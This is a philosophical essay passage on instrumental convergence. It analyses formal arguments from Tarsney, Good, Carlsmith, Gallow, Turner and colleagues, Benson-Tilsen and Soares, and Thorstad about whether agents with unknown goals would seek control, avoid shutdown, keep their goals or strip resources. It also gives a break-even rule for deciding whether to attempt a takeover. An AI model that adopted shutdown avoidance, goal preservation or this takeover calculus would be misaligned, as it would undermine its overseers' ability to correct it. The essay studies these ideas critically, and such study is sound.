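Tarsney's interior result guarantees that some risk is small enough to be worth taking, but that risk may be very small. If Z let travellers move only a hundredth of a percentage point, Ana would gain 0.0001 and should refuse any risk above about 1 in 5,000. The argument's fourth premise, that the gain from more control exceeds what is lost in getting it, therefore depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, which the proof doesn't establish.

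The interior result stops applying once an agent can secure its favourite outcome with certainty, because a certain outcome is a corner of the triangle and no set of lotteries can surround a corner. No larger set can then improve the agent's position.

### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that several familiar instrumental goals, including survival, are special cases of control. A dead agent can make no further choices, so death leaves it with a single lottery over what happens next. If a living agent could produce that same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option it would have if dead, and usually more in every direction.

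Suppose a retired teacher wants her village library to stay open, which has a 30% chance of happening without her. If she lives, she can sit at home and leave the chance at 30%, or campaign to raise it. She could also campaign against the library, which adds to her control but is no use to her. The argument assumes that sitting at home has the same consequences as dying. That assumption fails if her life insurance would pay for the library. Her death would then produce a lottery she can't choose while alive, so neither the set of lotteries available if she lives nor the set available if she dies contains the other. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a starker exception, an agent whose only goal is to end its own life, so sitting still is no substitute for dying.

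Information is a less obvious case, because knowing a fact doesn't look like having an option. Suppose a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a town tomorrow, where he can take pictures only if the weather is fine, which has a 50% chance. He gives good pictures a utility of 1, a wasted trip 0 and a day at home 0.4. Travelling has an expected utility of 0.5 and staying at home 0.4, so without more information he will travel.

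Now suppose he can look at a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the weather turns out fine or rainy. He can still ignore it and either travel or stay at home, so he has lost nothing. But he can also travel only if the forecast is fine. That gives him a 40% chance of pictures, a 10% chance of a wasted trip and a 50% chance of a day at home. If he tossed a coin instead of reading the forecast, the chances would be 25%, 25% and 50%. With the forecast, he can choose a lottery that he could not reach before, worth 0.6.

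The next table divides each option's expected utility between the two possible forecasts.

| Option | Forecast fine | Forecast rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Stay at home | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Better of the two | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without the forecast, the photographer has to choose one row, and the best total is 0.5. With the forecast, he can take the larger figure in each column. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this comparison always favours free information. If f(j, k) is the amount that act j contributes when the observation has result k, then

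Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is the value of observing before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if a single act is among the best after every possible result. A forecast that was right 55% of the time would leave a 45% chance of fine weather even after it predicted rain. Travelling would then be worth 0.45, still more than staying at home, so the photographer would travel either way and gain nothing from the forecast, just as Dan gains nothing from the bus.

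Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that others had reached similar results before Good. Frank Ramsey proved one in an unpublished note, and Savage proved another in 1954. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, in a paper that also contains the photographer example, though without these numbers. Good's theorem has conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" when stated without them.

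Money, energy and computing power are the natural candidates for the interior condition, because they help with so many things. Tarsney thinks the connection is weaker for them than for survival and information. One requirement, which is often nearly met, is that the agent can set the extra resources aside, so that a rich person can do everything a poorer one could.

A much harder requirement is that the resources let the agent shift probability towards *every* outcome. Suppose the outcomes include the weather, and a wedding guest cares only about whether the sun shines on the day. No amount of money would make sunshine more likely, so a fortune would be worth nothing to him, even though he is not indifferent between the outcomes. Money can therefore meet the interior condition only if the outcomes leave out everything that money can't affect, and an agent might care about those things.

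Tarsney concedes that both conditions are very demanding. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so one set of lotteries will rarely contain another. He defends the results as useful idealisations and compares them with Good's theorem, which is still informative even though information is almost never entirely free.

### Whether control is useful by definition

This proof is so short that it may only spell out the meaning of a word. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is, other things being equal, more likely to be able to reach an outcome it prefers. He adds that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

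Carlsmith, though, calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim about how agents behave, not something that follows from a definition. One possible exception he describes is a system that runs an electricity grid and plans carefully to supply only one of two towns, but never considers plans that would increase its own power. He also observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, but have little reason to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company. The money would be just as useful, but founding the company takes far more effort.

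Gallow takes the charge of triviality further. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. But in that sense, he says, birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful if you give up nothing to get them. Being useful in this sense is therefore not enough to show that intelligent machines will seek something.

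Gallow thinks power is no longer guaranteed to be useful if it means having more options. A long menu takes longer to read, and a person with more choices than others may attract resentment, so it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has selected. These cases don't refute the proof, because the long menu's set of lotteries doesn't contain the short menu's set. If the long menu takes a diner ten more minutes to read, it offers soup at ten past eight but not soup at eight, and those are different outcomes. But on this defence, much of what people ordinarily call "more options" doesn't count as more control.

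In reply to Gallow, Tarsney says that his results are elementary but not tautologies, except perhaps in the sense that all of mathematics is. He points out that Gallow's trivial definition refers to the agent's own ends, while a set of lotteries doesn't. He also thinks the results matter because they imply that agents will sometimes give something up or take risks for control, and they cover survival and information as special cases.

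The point about ends is a good one. On Tarsney's definition, Dan has more control with the bus than without it but gets no benefit, so it takes an argument to show when control benefits an agent. Gallow's candles remain a problem, though. A free box of candles that Ana can leave in a drawer also adds a few lotteries to her set, and the inclusion result applies to the candles just as it does to a free car. If the car matters more, it is because it changes the probabilities of things that many people care about, and no definition of control can establish that.

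An experiment that Carlsmith cites shows how much the usefulness of control depends on the surroundings. OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get past them. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their own room. Controlling the ramp helped the hiders because the seekers could use it to get over barriers, and it would not have helped in a game without them.

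### The conditions the proof needs

Every lottery at Y must be available at X exactly as it was, so X can't involve a fee, a delay or the trouble of finding out what is on offer. For information, Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that an observation must not change the thing observed. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up.

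The description of an outcome must also leave out how the agent reached it. Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which every outcome's description includes the agent's act, so different acts can never lead to the same outcome. In a grand-world decision, none of the lotteries available after seeking control is also available after declining it. Neither set of lotteries therefore contains the other, and neither of Tarsney's conditions holds. Gallow thinks that real decisions are grand-world decisions, because an agent may care about what it does as well as about what results.

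Otto, who wants only to do nothing, is such an agent. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, and that allowing for such agents would remove the guarantee that everyone with a preference chooses the larger set. Most people don't much mind which of two doors they came through, so leaving the door out of the description does no harm in their case, but doing so already assumes something about what they want.

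The agent gets the value u(X) only if it later picks the *best* lottery at X, so its later self has to keep the same goals and choose well. Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change and that they will go on maximising. Skyrms makes the same assumption explicit for Good's theorem, where the agent must be sure that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then act on them. Suppose Dan knows that by the time he reaches the junction he will be tired and will take the bus because it is warm. He expects 0.1 with the bus and 0.25 without it, so by his present standards he should hope that there is no bus.

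Finally, other people must not react to the mere fact that the agent has the options. Their responses to what the agent *does* can be part of the tree. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but are too deferential to object to anything else. Each of them has complete control over the toppings, because the others would go along with any suggestion. But if people behave differently merely because an option exists, they change the probabilities attached to the other options as well. Suppose a bus is waiting that Dan doesn't intend to take, but drivers who see it are less willing to stop for him, and his chance of reaching the ceremony by hitchhiking falls from 40% to 20%. The lottery (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is then no longer available at X. The best he can do there is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which is worth 0.15 to him instead of 0.25.

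## Testing the claim for agents whose goals are unknown

Adding a bus at the junction helps Ana and makes no difference to Dan, so an observer who knew only that some traveller was waiting there could not tell whether the traveller would pay for a bus. Premise 3 is about agents whose goals are unknown in this way. According to premise 3, more control usually raises the best available expected utility for nearly all final goals. If that is true, an observer can expect an agent to find control useful without knowing its final goals.

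The inclusion result guarantees only that a larger set of lotteries is never worse than a smaller set it contains. To find out how often the larger set is better, several writers have imagined drawing a utility function at random and checking which option is best under it. If one option is best under a large share of the possible utility functions, it is a reasonable guess at what an agent with unknown goals would choose.

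### One final state against two

A machine must go left or right. Going left leads to a single state, where it will stay forever. Going right lets it choose between two states, and it will stay forever in the one it chooses. We assign each of the three states a utility between 0 and 1, drawn independently and uniformly at random. Each state is equally likely to have the highest utility, so the best state is on the right with probability 2/3.

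The size of the advantage takes a little more work. The left state is worth 1/2 on average. On the right the machine takes the better of two states. The chance that both have utilities of at most x is x², so the better one has a probability density of 2x, and its average is

∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3.

With n states on the right, the chance that the best state lies there is n/(n + 1). The expected utility of the best state on that side is also n/(n + 1). For nine states, both figures are 0.9. Adding a second state raises the expected utility by about 0.17, but adding a tenth raises it by less than 0.01.

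The probability of 2/3 requires only that the three states are interchangeable and never tie, but the averages depend on the uniform distribution. If almost every state were worth close to 0, both averages would be close to 0, and the best state would still be on the right two times in three.

The advantage also depends on whether the machine can choose between the two states on the right. If a coin toss picked the state instead, going right would be worth the average of their utilities. That average is as likely to fall below the left state's utility as above it, so the machine would go right only half the time.

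More awkwardly, the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the left state is being switched off, and the machine can choose whether its indicator light stays on. If we count "off with the light on" and "off with the light off" as separate states, each side has two states and the probability falls to 1/2, even though few agents would care about the light.

### Paths through many states

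*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result for agents that act over many steps. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. The agent also collects a reward that depends only on its current state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy has the greatest expected total of discounted rewards.

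Their main example amounts to a hall with three exits. One exit leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, each with two spots beyond its entrance. Once the agent leaves the hall, it cannot come back. In the right room, it can stay at either spot or move between them. In the left room, it can stay at only one spot and has to return there after each visit to the other.

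Turner and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each state, discounting later visits just as they discount later rewards. If nothing is left to chance and the policy passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, this *visit distribution* is

f = e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …,

where e(s) stands for one visit to state s. Multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the value of the policy. The table shows this for γ = 1/2 and an agent that starts at a spot with a reward of 0.3, next to a spot with a reward of 0.9.

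| Policy | Visits to first spot | Visits to second spot | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the first spot | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Go back and forth | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1.0 |
| Move to the second spot and stay | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The agent can follow the policy in the last row only in the right-hand room, so that room offers a larger set of visit distributions, much as one decision tree may offer a larger set of lotteries than another.

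The measure of power is an average of what different goals could get from a state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, V* is the value of the best policy from s under that function, and E averages over the reward functions we think possible. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the expected reward of a single state, and a spot in the right-hand room has 2/3, the expected reward of the better of two states. The spot in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has less, about 0.61 when γ is 1/2, because the agent can visit the other spot only every second step.

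Power in this sense depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them reward only shutdown, shutdown has the most power. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues start with any assignment of rewards to states and count the ways of rearranging those rewards that favour each option. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if, for every initial assignment, at least as many rearrangements strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. Here is the count for the fork with one state on the left and two on the right.

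| Rewards to distribute | Rearrangements | Right better | Left better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The proof pairs each reward function that makes the left-hand room better with one that swaps the two rooms' rewards spot for spot. The swapped function makes the right-hand room better, because the agent can do everything there that it can do in the left, with the names of the spots changed. Each function that favours the left has a different partner, so these functions can't outnumber those that favour the right. An even split would satisfy the definition, so "most" here is weaker than in ordinary speech. But the agent also has an extra policy in the right-hand room, which gives the right a strict majority for some sets of rewards.

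Turner and colleagues show that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions at any discount rate, if the environment has the right symmetries. They concede that these are hard to satisfy. The conditions are easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, because only the states in which it can end up matter. If such an agent could settle in any of several states, then for any one of them, most reward functions favour ending up in a different one. Shutdown is one of these states, and the agent can't leave it, so under most reward functions the agent has to avoid being shut down. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules but discarding the usual score. If a ghost would catch the player on the left, most reward functions favour going another way, because the player can reach thousands of other long-run patterns by staying alive.

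This supports premise 3, though Turner and colleagues note some limits. Seeking power can be a detour for most reward functions, because a few goals that do extremely well in a state can raise its average even if most goals do slightly better elsewhere. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. They concern options and shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with little discounting will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

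### Regions the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had already modeled resources directly, without drawing goals at random. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent assigns its resources to regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states, and the question is what it will do in a region whose state it is indifferent to.

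Whether an agent takes resources from a region it doesn't care about depends on what "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a "cheap lunch", a course of action in the region that produces new resources and returns any it borrowed, as a solar panel generates more energy than was used to make it. If the best plan for the other regions leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch, at least one optimal strategy takes it. If the extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get, *every* optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. An agent that cares slightly about the region may still take its resources, for example if the region's best and worst states differ by 5 units of utility and using the resources elsewhere would add 6.

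Their worked example is a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, except in one region that it doesn't care about. Suppose this region has three bits and there are three 0s elsewhere. The agent burns all three bits and turns all the 0s into 1s. If there were only one 0 elsewhere, burning more than one bit would gain it nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this case by assuming that there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as there are bits in the neglected region. Their agent strips the region because it still has a use for the energy, and an agent whose goal is easily satisfied might not strip it.

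The model adds support for premise 3 by giving a reason to expect resources, as well as options, to be useful for many goals. It doesn't show how many goals meet its conditions. It also treats the agent as separate from its environment, which makes survival awkward to represent. It can handle rivals only by assuming that the agent can predict their actions.

### Three biases and four missing items

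Gallow returns to random goals and tests the items on Bostrom's list. His example is Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires could be anything. He gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies her desires, and imagines an observer who doesn't know these numbers. The observer expects the same number for every world, thinks each number is as likely to be a given distance above that expected value as below it, and would learn nothing about one world's number from the others.

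In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is gardening. The figure for the fork was 2/3 because the machine had a further choice to make after going right. A one-off act comes with a fixed lottery, like the version of the fork with the coin toss.

With three or more acts, the acts need not be equally likely to be chosen, and this produces the first of Gallow's biases. For example, one act might lead to a particular world for certain, while each of two others leads to one of a different pair of worlds on a coin toss. If the desires for all five worlds come from the same normal distribution, the certain act is best with a probability of about 37%, and each of the gambles with about 32%. An average of two numbers varies less than a single number, so each gamble is less likely than the certain act to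 be the best or the worst of the three. Sia is therefore somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or better technology would generally leave less to chance. If Sia improved her own intelligence, she might well leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. Gallow also warns that an act can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely overall. He compares the bias to people's preference for round numbers. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

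Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep her desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them, after which she is certain to choose a. He allows that she may care about the change itself, so getting a with new desires and getting a with old ones are different worlds. As in the fork, one option gives her a particular world, while the other, keeping her desires, gives her the better of two. If the observer has no more reason to expect her to prefer one of the three worlds than another, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. The result may differ in other decisions, but the same mechanism should operate in many of them.

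The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees one of five prizes each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. On the first day she compares the first prize with the best of the other four, so she waits with probability 4/5. This holds if she works backwards from what her later self will do. It also holds if she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, because four of the five plans begin with waiting.

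Gallow does not find a general tendency to seek survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. He illustrates the point about survival with a game played by Sia, an agent whose goals are unknown. She can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With five rounds there are six possible plans, and only one begins with the safe option. If each plan is equally likely to be best, she will probably play roulette, even though it has a one-in-six chance of killing her.

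The example shows that a bias towards possible later choices is different from a bias towards staying alive, but only because the safe life it offers has no further choices in it. Most agents must stay alive to keep choices available, and in those cases Gallow's own bias favours survival, as he accepts when he says that the two may overlap. Something similar holds for resources that open up later options. He rejects only a bias that holds across decisions in general.

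Gallow's assumptions are also less favourable to instrumental convergence than those of Turner and colleagues, whose agents are rewarded for states and can't care how they reached them. Gallow lets Sia care about her own acts and still finds that she tends to keep her options open. That tendency therefore has better support than anything else on the list, except perhaps keeping one's desires.

### Why no ranking by power always predicts choice

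Tarsney thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and surroundings, such as rewards that add up over time or a universe divided into separate regions. His version requires less. An agent has a random utility function if swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how probable a function is, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and an agent indifferent to everything has probability zero. He does not assume that utilities are independent or symmetric around an average.

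Tarsney extends the inclusion result to more pairs of positions by ignoring which outcome is which. Position X has at least as much power as Y in this wider sense if we can rename the outcomes in Y's lotteries so that X offers all of them. A random agent is equally likely to prefer Y or its renamed copy, since renaming changes no probabilities. X offers everything in the copy, so the agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y.

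This establishes only "at least as likely", not "more likely". Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of the two from going down, so going down gives more power in the wider sense. But outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2. If it prefers 1 it goes up, and if it prefers 2 it goes down. A random agent does each half the time, and the additional lottery doesn't affect whether it goes up or down.

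The extra power matters if the renamed copy of Y lies in the interior of X's set, with room around it in every direction. Agents that prefer the copy to Y will choose X. So will some agents that only slightly prefer Y to the copy, because the extra room makes X better for them. Agents therefore choose X more than half the time, though those with a strong preference for what Y offers may still choose Y.

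Many pairs of positions are still unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking, including one based on a numerical measure of power, can predict the choices of random agents, as he defines them. His proof uses two options, which we can work through with four outcomes.

Option A lets the agent remove one of four outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. One agent dislikes a single outcome and assigns it a utility of 0, with 1 for each of the others. Another agent likes a single outcome and assigns it a utility of 1, with 0 for each of the others.

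| Agent | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With A, the agent that dislikes one outcome can remove it, but with B it can't get the chance of that outcome below 1/6. The agent that likes only one outcome can get at most a 1/3 chance of it with A, by removing one of the others, but B gives it a 1/2 chance.

Suppose there are two sources of random agents. Nearly all agents from the first dislike one outcome, and nearly all from the second like only one. That outcome varies at random, and each source very occasionally produces an agent of some other kind, so both meet Tarsney's three conditions. Agents from the first source nearly always choose A, and agents from the second nearly always choose B. No single ranking of A and B is therefore right for both sources, and ranking them equally is wrong for both.

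Tarsney mentions a natural candidate for a measure of power, which is the average, over every set of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent can give that set. With four outcomes there are sixteen sets, counting the empty one. The probabilities add up to 10⅓ for both A and B, so the measure rates the options as equally powerful and can't be used to predict that one population will nearly always choose A and the other B.

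A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. If we arrange an agent's four utilities from lowest to highest as u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄, the expected utility of A minus that of B is

(u₂ + u₃ − u₁ − u₄)/6.

The agent prefers A if its two middle utilities add up to more than its best and worst. If the utilities are independent and uniform, this happens exactly half the time. It also happens half the time under Gallow's assumptions, because desires that are symmetric around an average favour neither option. The random draw gives a definite answer in these cases only because we assume that agents' goals have a certain shape, and ignorance about their goals gives us no reason to expect that shape.

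The result weakens predictions about *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, less than it weakens others. An agent with absolute power would get a utility of 1 in both rows of the table, and no other position can be better for any agent. Tarsney adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But how much an agent would gain from such power still depends on its goal. The agent that dislikes one outcome already has a utility of 1 with option A, so it would gain nothing. The agent that likes only one outcome could get at best 1/2 before, so absolute power would double its expected utility.

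### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to drawing conclusions about actual machines from theorems of this kind, focusing on the work of Turner and colleagues. He challenges the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue certain things to a degree that permanently disempowered humanity. This claim is stronger than premise 3, but some of his objections apply to the premise as well.

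Thorstad first objects that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which an agent may do without trying to dominate anyone. Turner and colleagues define power as a good position from which to pursue one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or to drink green tea. Thorstad also argues that an agent can value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

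The best reply uses a result from Benson-Tilsen and Soares to connect goals in general with competition for resources. They show that an agent will strip a region of resources if doing so brings it more utility elsewhere than it loses in the region. But the reply works only for agents that care little about the region, an assumption about goals that the theorem does not justify. Thorstad is right that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not settle how much control agents will seek. However, Premise 3 requires only that control be useful to nearly all agents, and the objection does not challenge that.

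His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might do nothing but count sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the two rooms, and the theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem therefore face a dilemma. If they accept the conclusion, there is an easy way to make machines harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, they give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

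It seems best to accept that a bare count of states means little, and to count only differences that agents are likely to care about. Suppose an agent can settle in one of 97 states in Dreamland or one of 3 states outside it. If all 100 utilities are independent and come from the same distribution, the best state is in Dreamland with probability 97%. If the agent must give all the Dreamland states the same utility, they count as one state against three, and that probability falls to 25%. A defender can therefore keep the conclusion that most agents would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland.

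This requires the further premise that agents' goals are more likely to distinguish between states of the outside world than between ways of counting sheep. That is plausible for machines that people build to do work in the world. But it is an assumption about those machines' goals, and the method was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Thorstad's last objection is that facts about rearranged values are "motivationally inert", meaning they don't influence what an agent does. He imagines an agent in the two-room building. It values shutdown at 3, two spots in the left-hand room at 2 each, two spots in the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down because it acts on the values it has, even though it would do something else under many rearrangements of the same numbers.

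Thorstad also doubts another possible reading, that the agent was lucky because it could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. With a different upbringing he might have had other values, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had these two reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do doesn't make this more plausible, even though most rearrangements of the longer list favour some crime.

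A defender can reply that the count was only a starting point. Turner and colleagues observe that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They claim only that, without such information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power when their conditions hold. Tarsney likewise does not argue that the goals of actual machines will be close to random. The case of the old lady is persuasive because we know a lot about how people acquire their values, but we may know much less about a new kind of machine.

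The reply makes the theorems more modest and leaves the important question to evidence about how agents get their goals. In Thorstad's example, the agent values shutdown most out of eight states. Shutdown keeps the top value in 21 of the 28 ways to swap the values of two states, so a training error that swapped two values at random would leave it on top three times out of four. If training were so unreliable that every rearrangement of the values was equally likely, shutdown would stay on top only one time in eight. Turner and colleagues do not model training, so their theorem gives no reason to prefer either figure.

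## Counting the costs and the reactions of others

Premises 2 and 3 compare having more control with having less. But an agent with less control has to acquire more, and its attempt may fail, use up things it values or provoke other people. According to premise 4, the gain from more control exceeds what the agent loses in getting it.

### The break-even rule

Let q be the probability that an attempt to gain control succeeds. An agent that maximises expected utility should make the attempt only if

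q · U(success) + (1 − q) · U(failure) − cost > U(present position).

U(success) is the expected utility of the best lottery the agent could reach with the added control, and U(failure) is the expected utility of the best lottery left to it after a failed attempt. The cost is whatever the agent gives up whether or not the attempt succeeds, measured on the same scale. U(present position) is the highest expected utility the agent can get without the attempt, including anything it could gain by smaller and safer steps.

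Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and there is no other cost. The rule then reduces to q > U(present position). An agent whose present position is worth 0.9 needs a better than 90% chance of success, and one whose position is worth 0.1 needs a better than 10% chance. If both have a 50% chance, the first should stay where it is and the second should try, even though both would like to have control. This follows from the definition of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, on which a position worth 0.9 is one the agent values exactly as much as a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of failure.

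The threshold also depends on what failure does to the agent and on what the attempt costs.

| Present position | Failure worth 0, no cost | Failure worth 0, cost of 0.05 | Failure changes nothing, cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | q above 90% | q above 95% | q above 50% |
| 0.1 | q above 10% | q above 15% | q above about 6% |

A contented agent may therefore still gamble if it can fail safely. If neither trying nor failing would leave the agent worse off, any chance of success would be enough reason for either agent to try.

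In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith makes the same comparison in words and says that his earlier work left it too vague. His example is an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money if she has to live that way, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied she is with her job.

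Suppose the money and life on the run are worth 1 to her, prison 0 and her job 0.6. Half of all failures end in prison, and in the other half nobody notices and she keeps her job, so failure is worth 0.3. If her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of an attempt by 0.1, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.55. That is less than her job is worth, so she stays honest. If her job were worth only 0.4, failure would be worth 0.2 and the attempt 0.5, so she would steal. Her employer can therefore deter her with better pay as well as better security. Carlsmith observes that societies similarly combine ways of dealing with crime, making it hard to get away with and teaching children that it is wrong.

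The calculation is much simpler for an agent that can take over the world easily and by many different routes. Carlsmith points out that such an agent need not worry about failure and can probably find a route it doesn't much mind taking. As q approaches 1 and the cost approaches 0, the rule becomes U(success) > U(present position), and even an agent at 0.9 should go ahead. He thinks much of the classic argument about artificial intelligence assumes a machine this powerful. He finds it worryingly plausible that one could exist, but regards the incentives of less dominant machines as a much more open question.

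For those machines, much depends on the value of the alternative. A reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's analysis, guessed that an AI would value its best harmless alternative at close to zero because its values would hardly overlap with ours. Even a small chance of success would then be worth taking. But an agent can share few of our values and still do well in a world that other people run. One that wants only a quiet warehouse in which to sort bolts could be at 0.9 as soon as people leave it alone. The alternative is worth close to zero only if the agent's goal is also hard to satisfy in such a world.

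### Whether greater ability makes costs small

People sometimes reply that a superintelligence would find the costs of gaining resources far lower than we do. Gallow objects that "a cost is something you don't want", so anyone who says that an agent's costs are low is assuming something about its desires. His example is a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

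The objection works better for some terms of the rule than for others. Greater ability tends to raise q and shorten the time an attempt takes, both of which help an agent in a hurry. Even so, a very capable milk-carrier should skip any detour that takes longer than it saves. Ability also doesn't change how much an agent minds breaking a promise or how much it likes the world as it is.

Unknown goals also make it unclear whether failure is bad for the agent. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent with random goals would seek power with a limited chance of success and a high price for failure. A small model gives one answer. Suppose there are three outcomes, which are the present state of affairs, shutdown and a third state. An attempt that succeeds lets the agent choose any of the three, and one that fails leads to shutdown. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, as in the fork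 with three states, the agent should make the attempt with probability

1/2 + q/6.

At q = 0.3 the probability is 55%, and it never exceeds two-thirds. It starts at 50% because half of these agents prefer shutdown to the present state, so for them failure is an improvement. Only one agent in six ranks the third state first and shutdown last, and so could either gain or lose, which is the situation the rule was meant to describe.

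To predict that most agents would make a dangerous bid for power, we therefore need more than a count of goals. We need evidence that these agents dislike the present and have a good chance of winning, or that they have little to lose.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates the two parts of Bostrom's definition of a convergent instrumental value and adds a stronger claim:

1. *Goal Realization.* Certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations.
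2. *Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.* They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits he sometimes compromises on these values, but he won't abandon them for a large gain.

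In the break-even rule, getting away with the robbery means that q is 1. Suppose the money would add 0.2 to Thorstad's utility through what he could buy, while the harm and unfairness of the robbery would subtract 0.5. The robbery would then leave him worse off by 0.3, even with no risk of failure. If he inherited the same sum, he would gain the full 0.2. The first claim is that money helps with many goals, each considered separately, while the second depends on the agent's total utility, which includes how the act of getting the money affects its other goals.

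The utility function already includes Thorstad's concern for other people, so one can't make the robbery more attractive by objecting that an expected-utility maximiser has only one goal, to get the highest expected utility.

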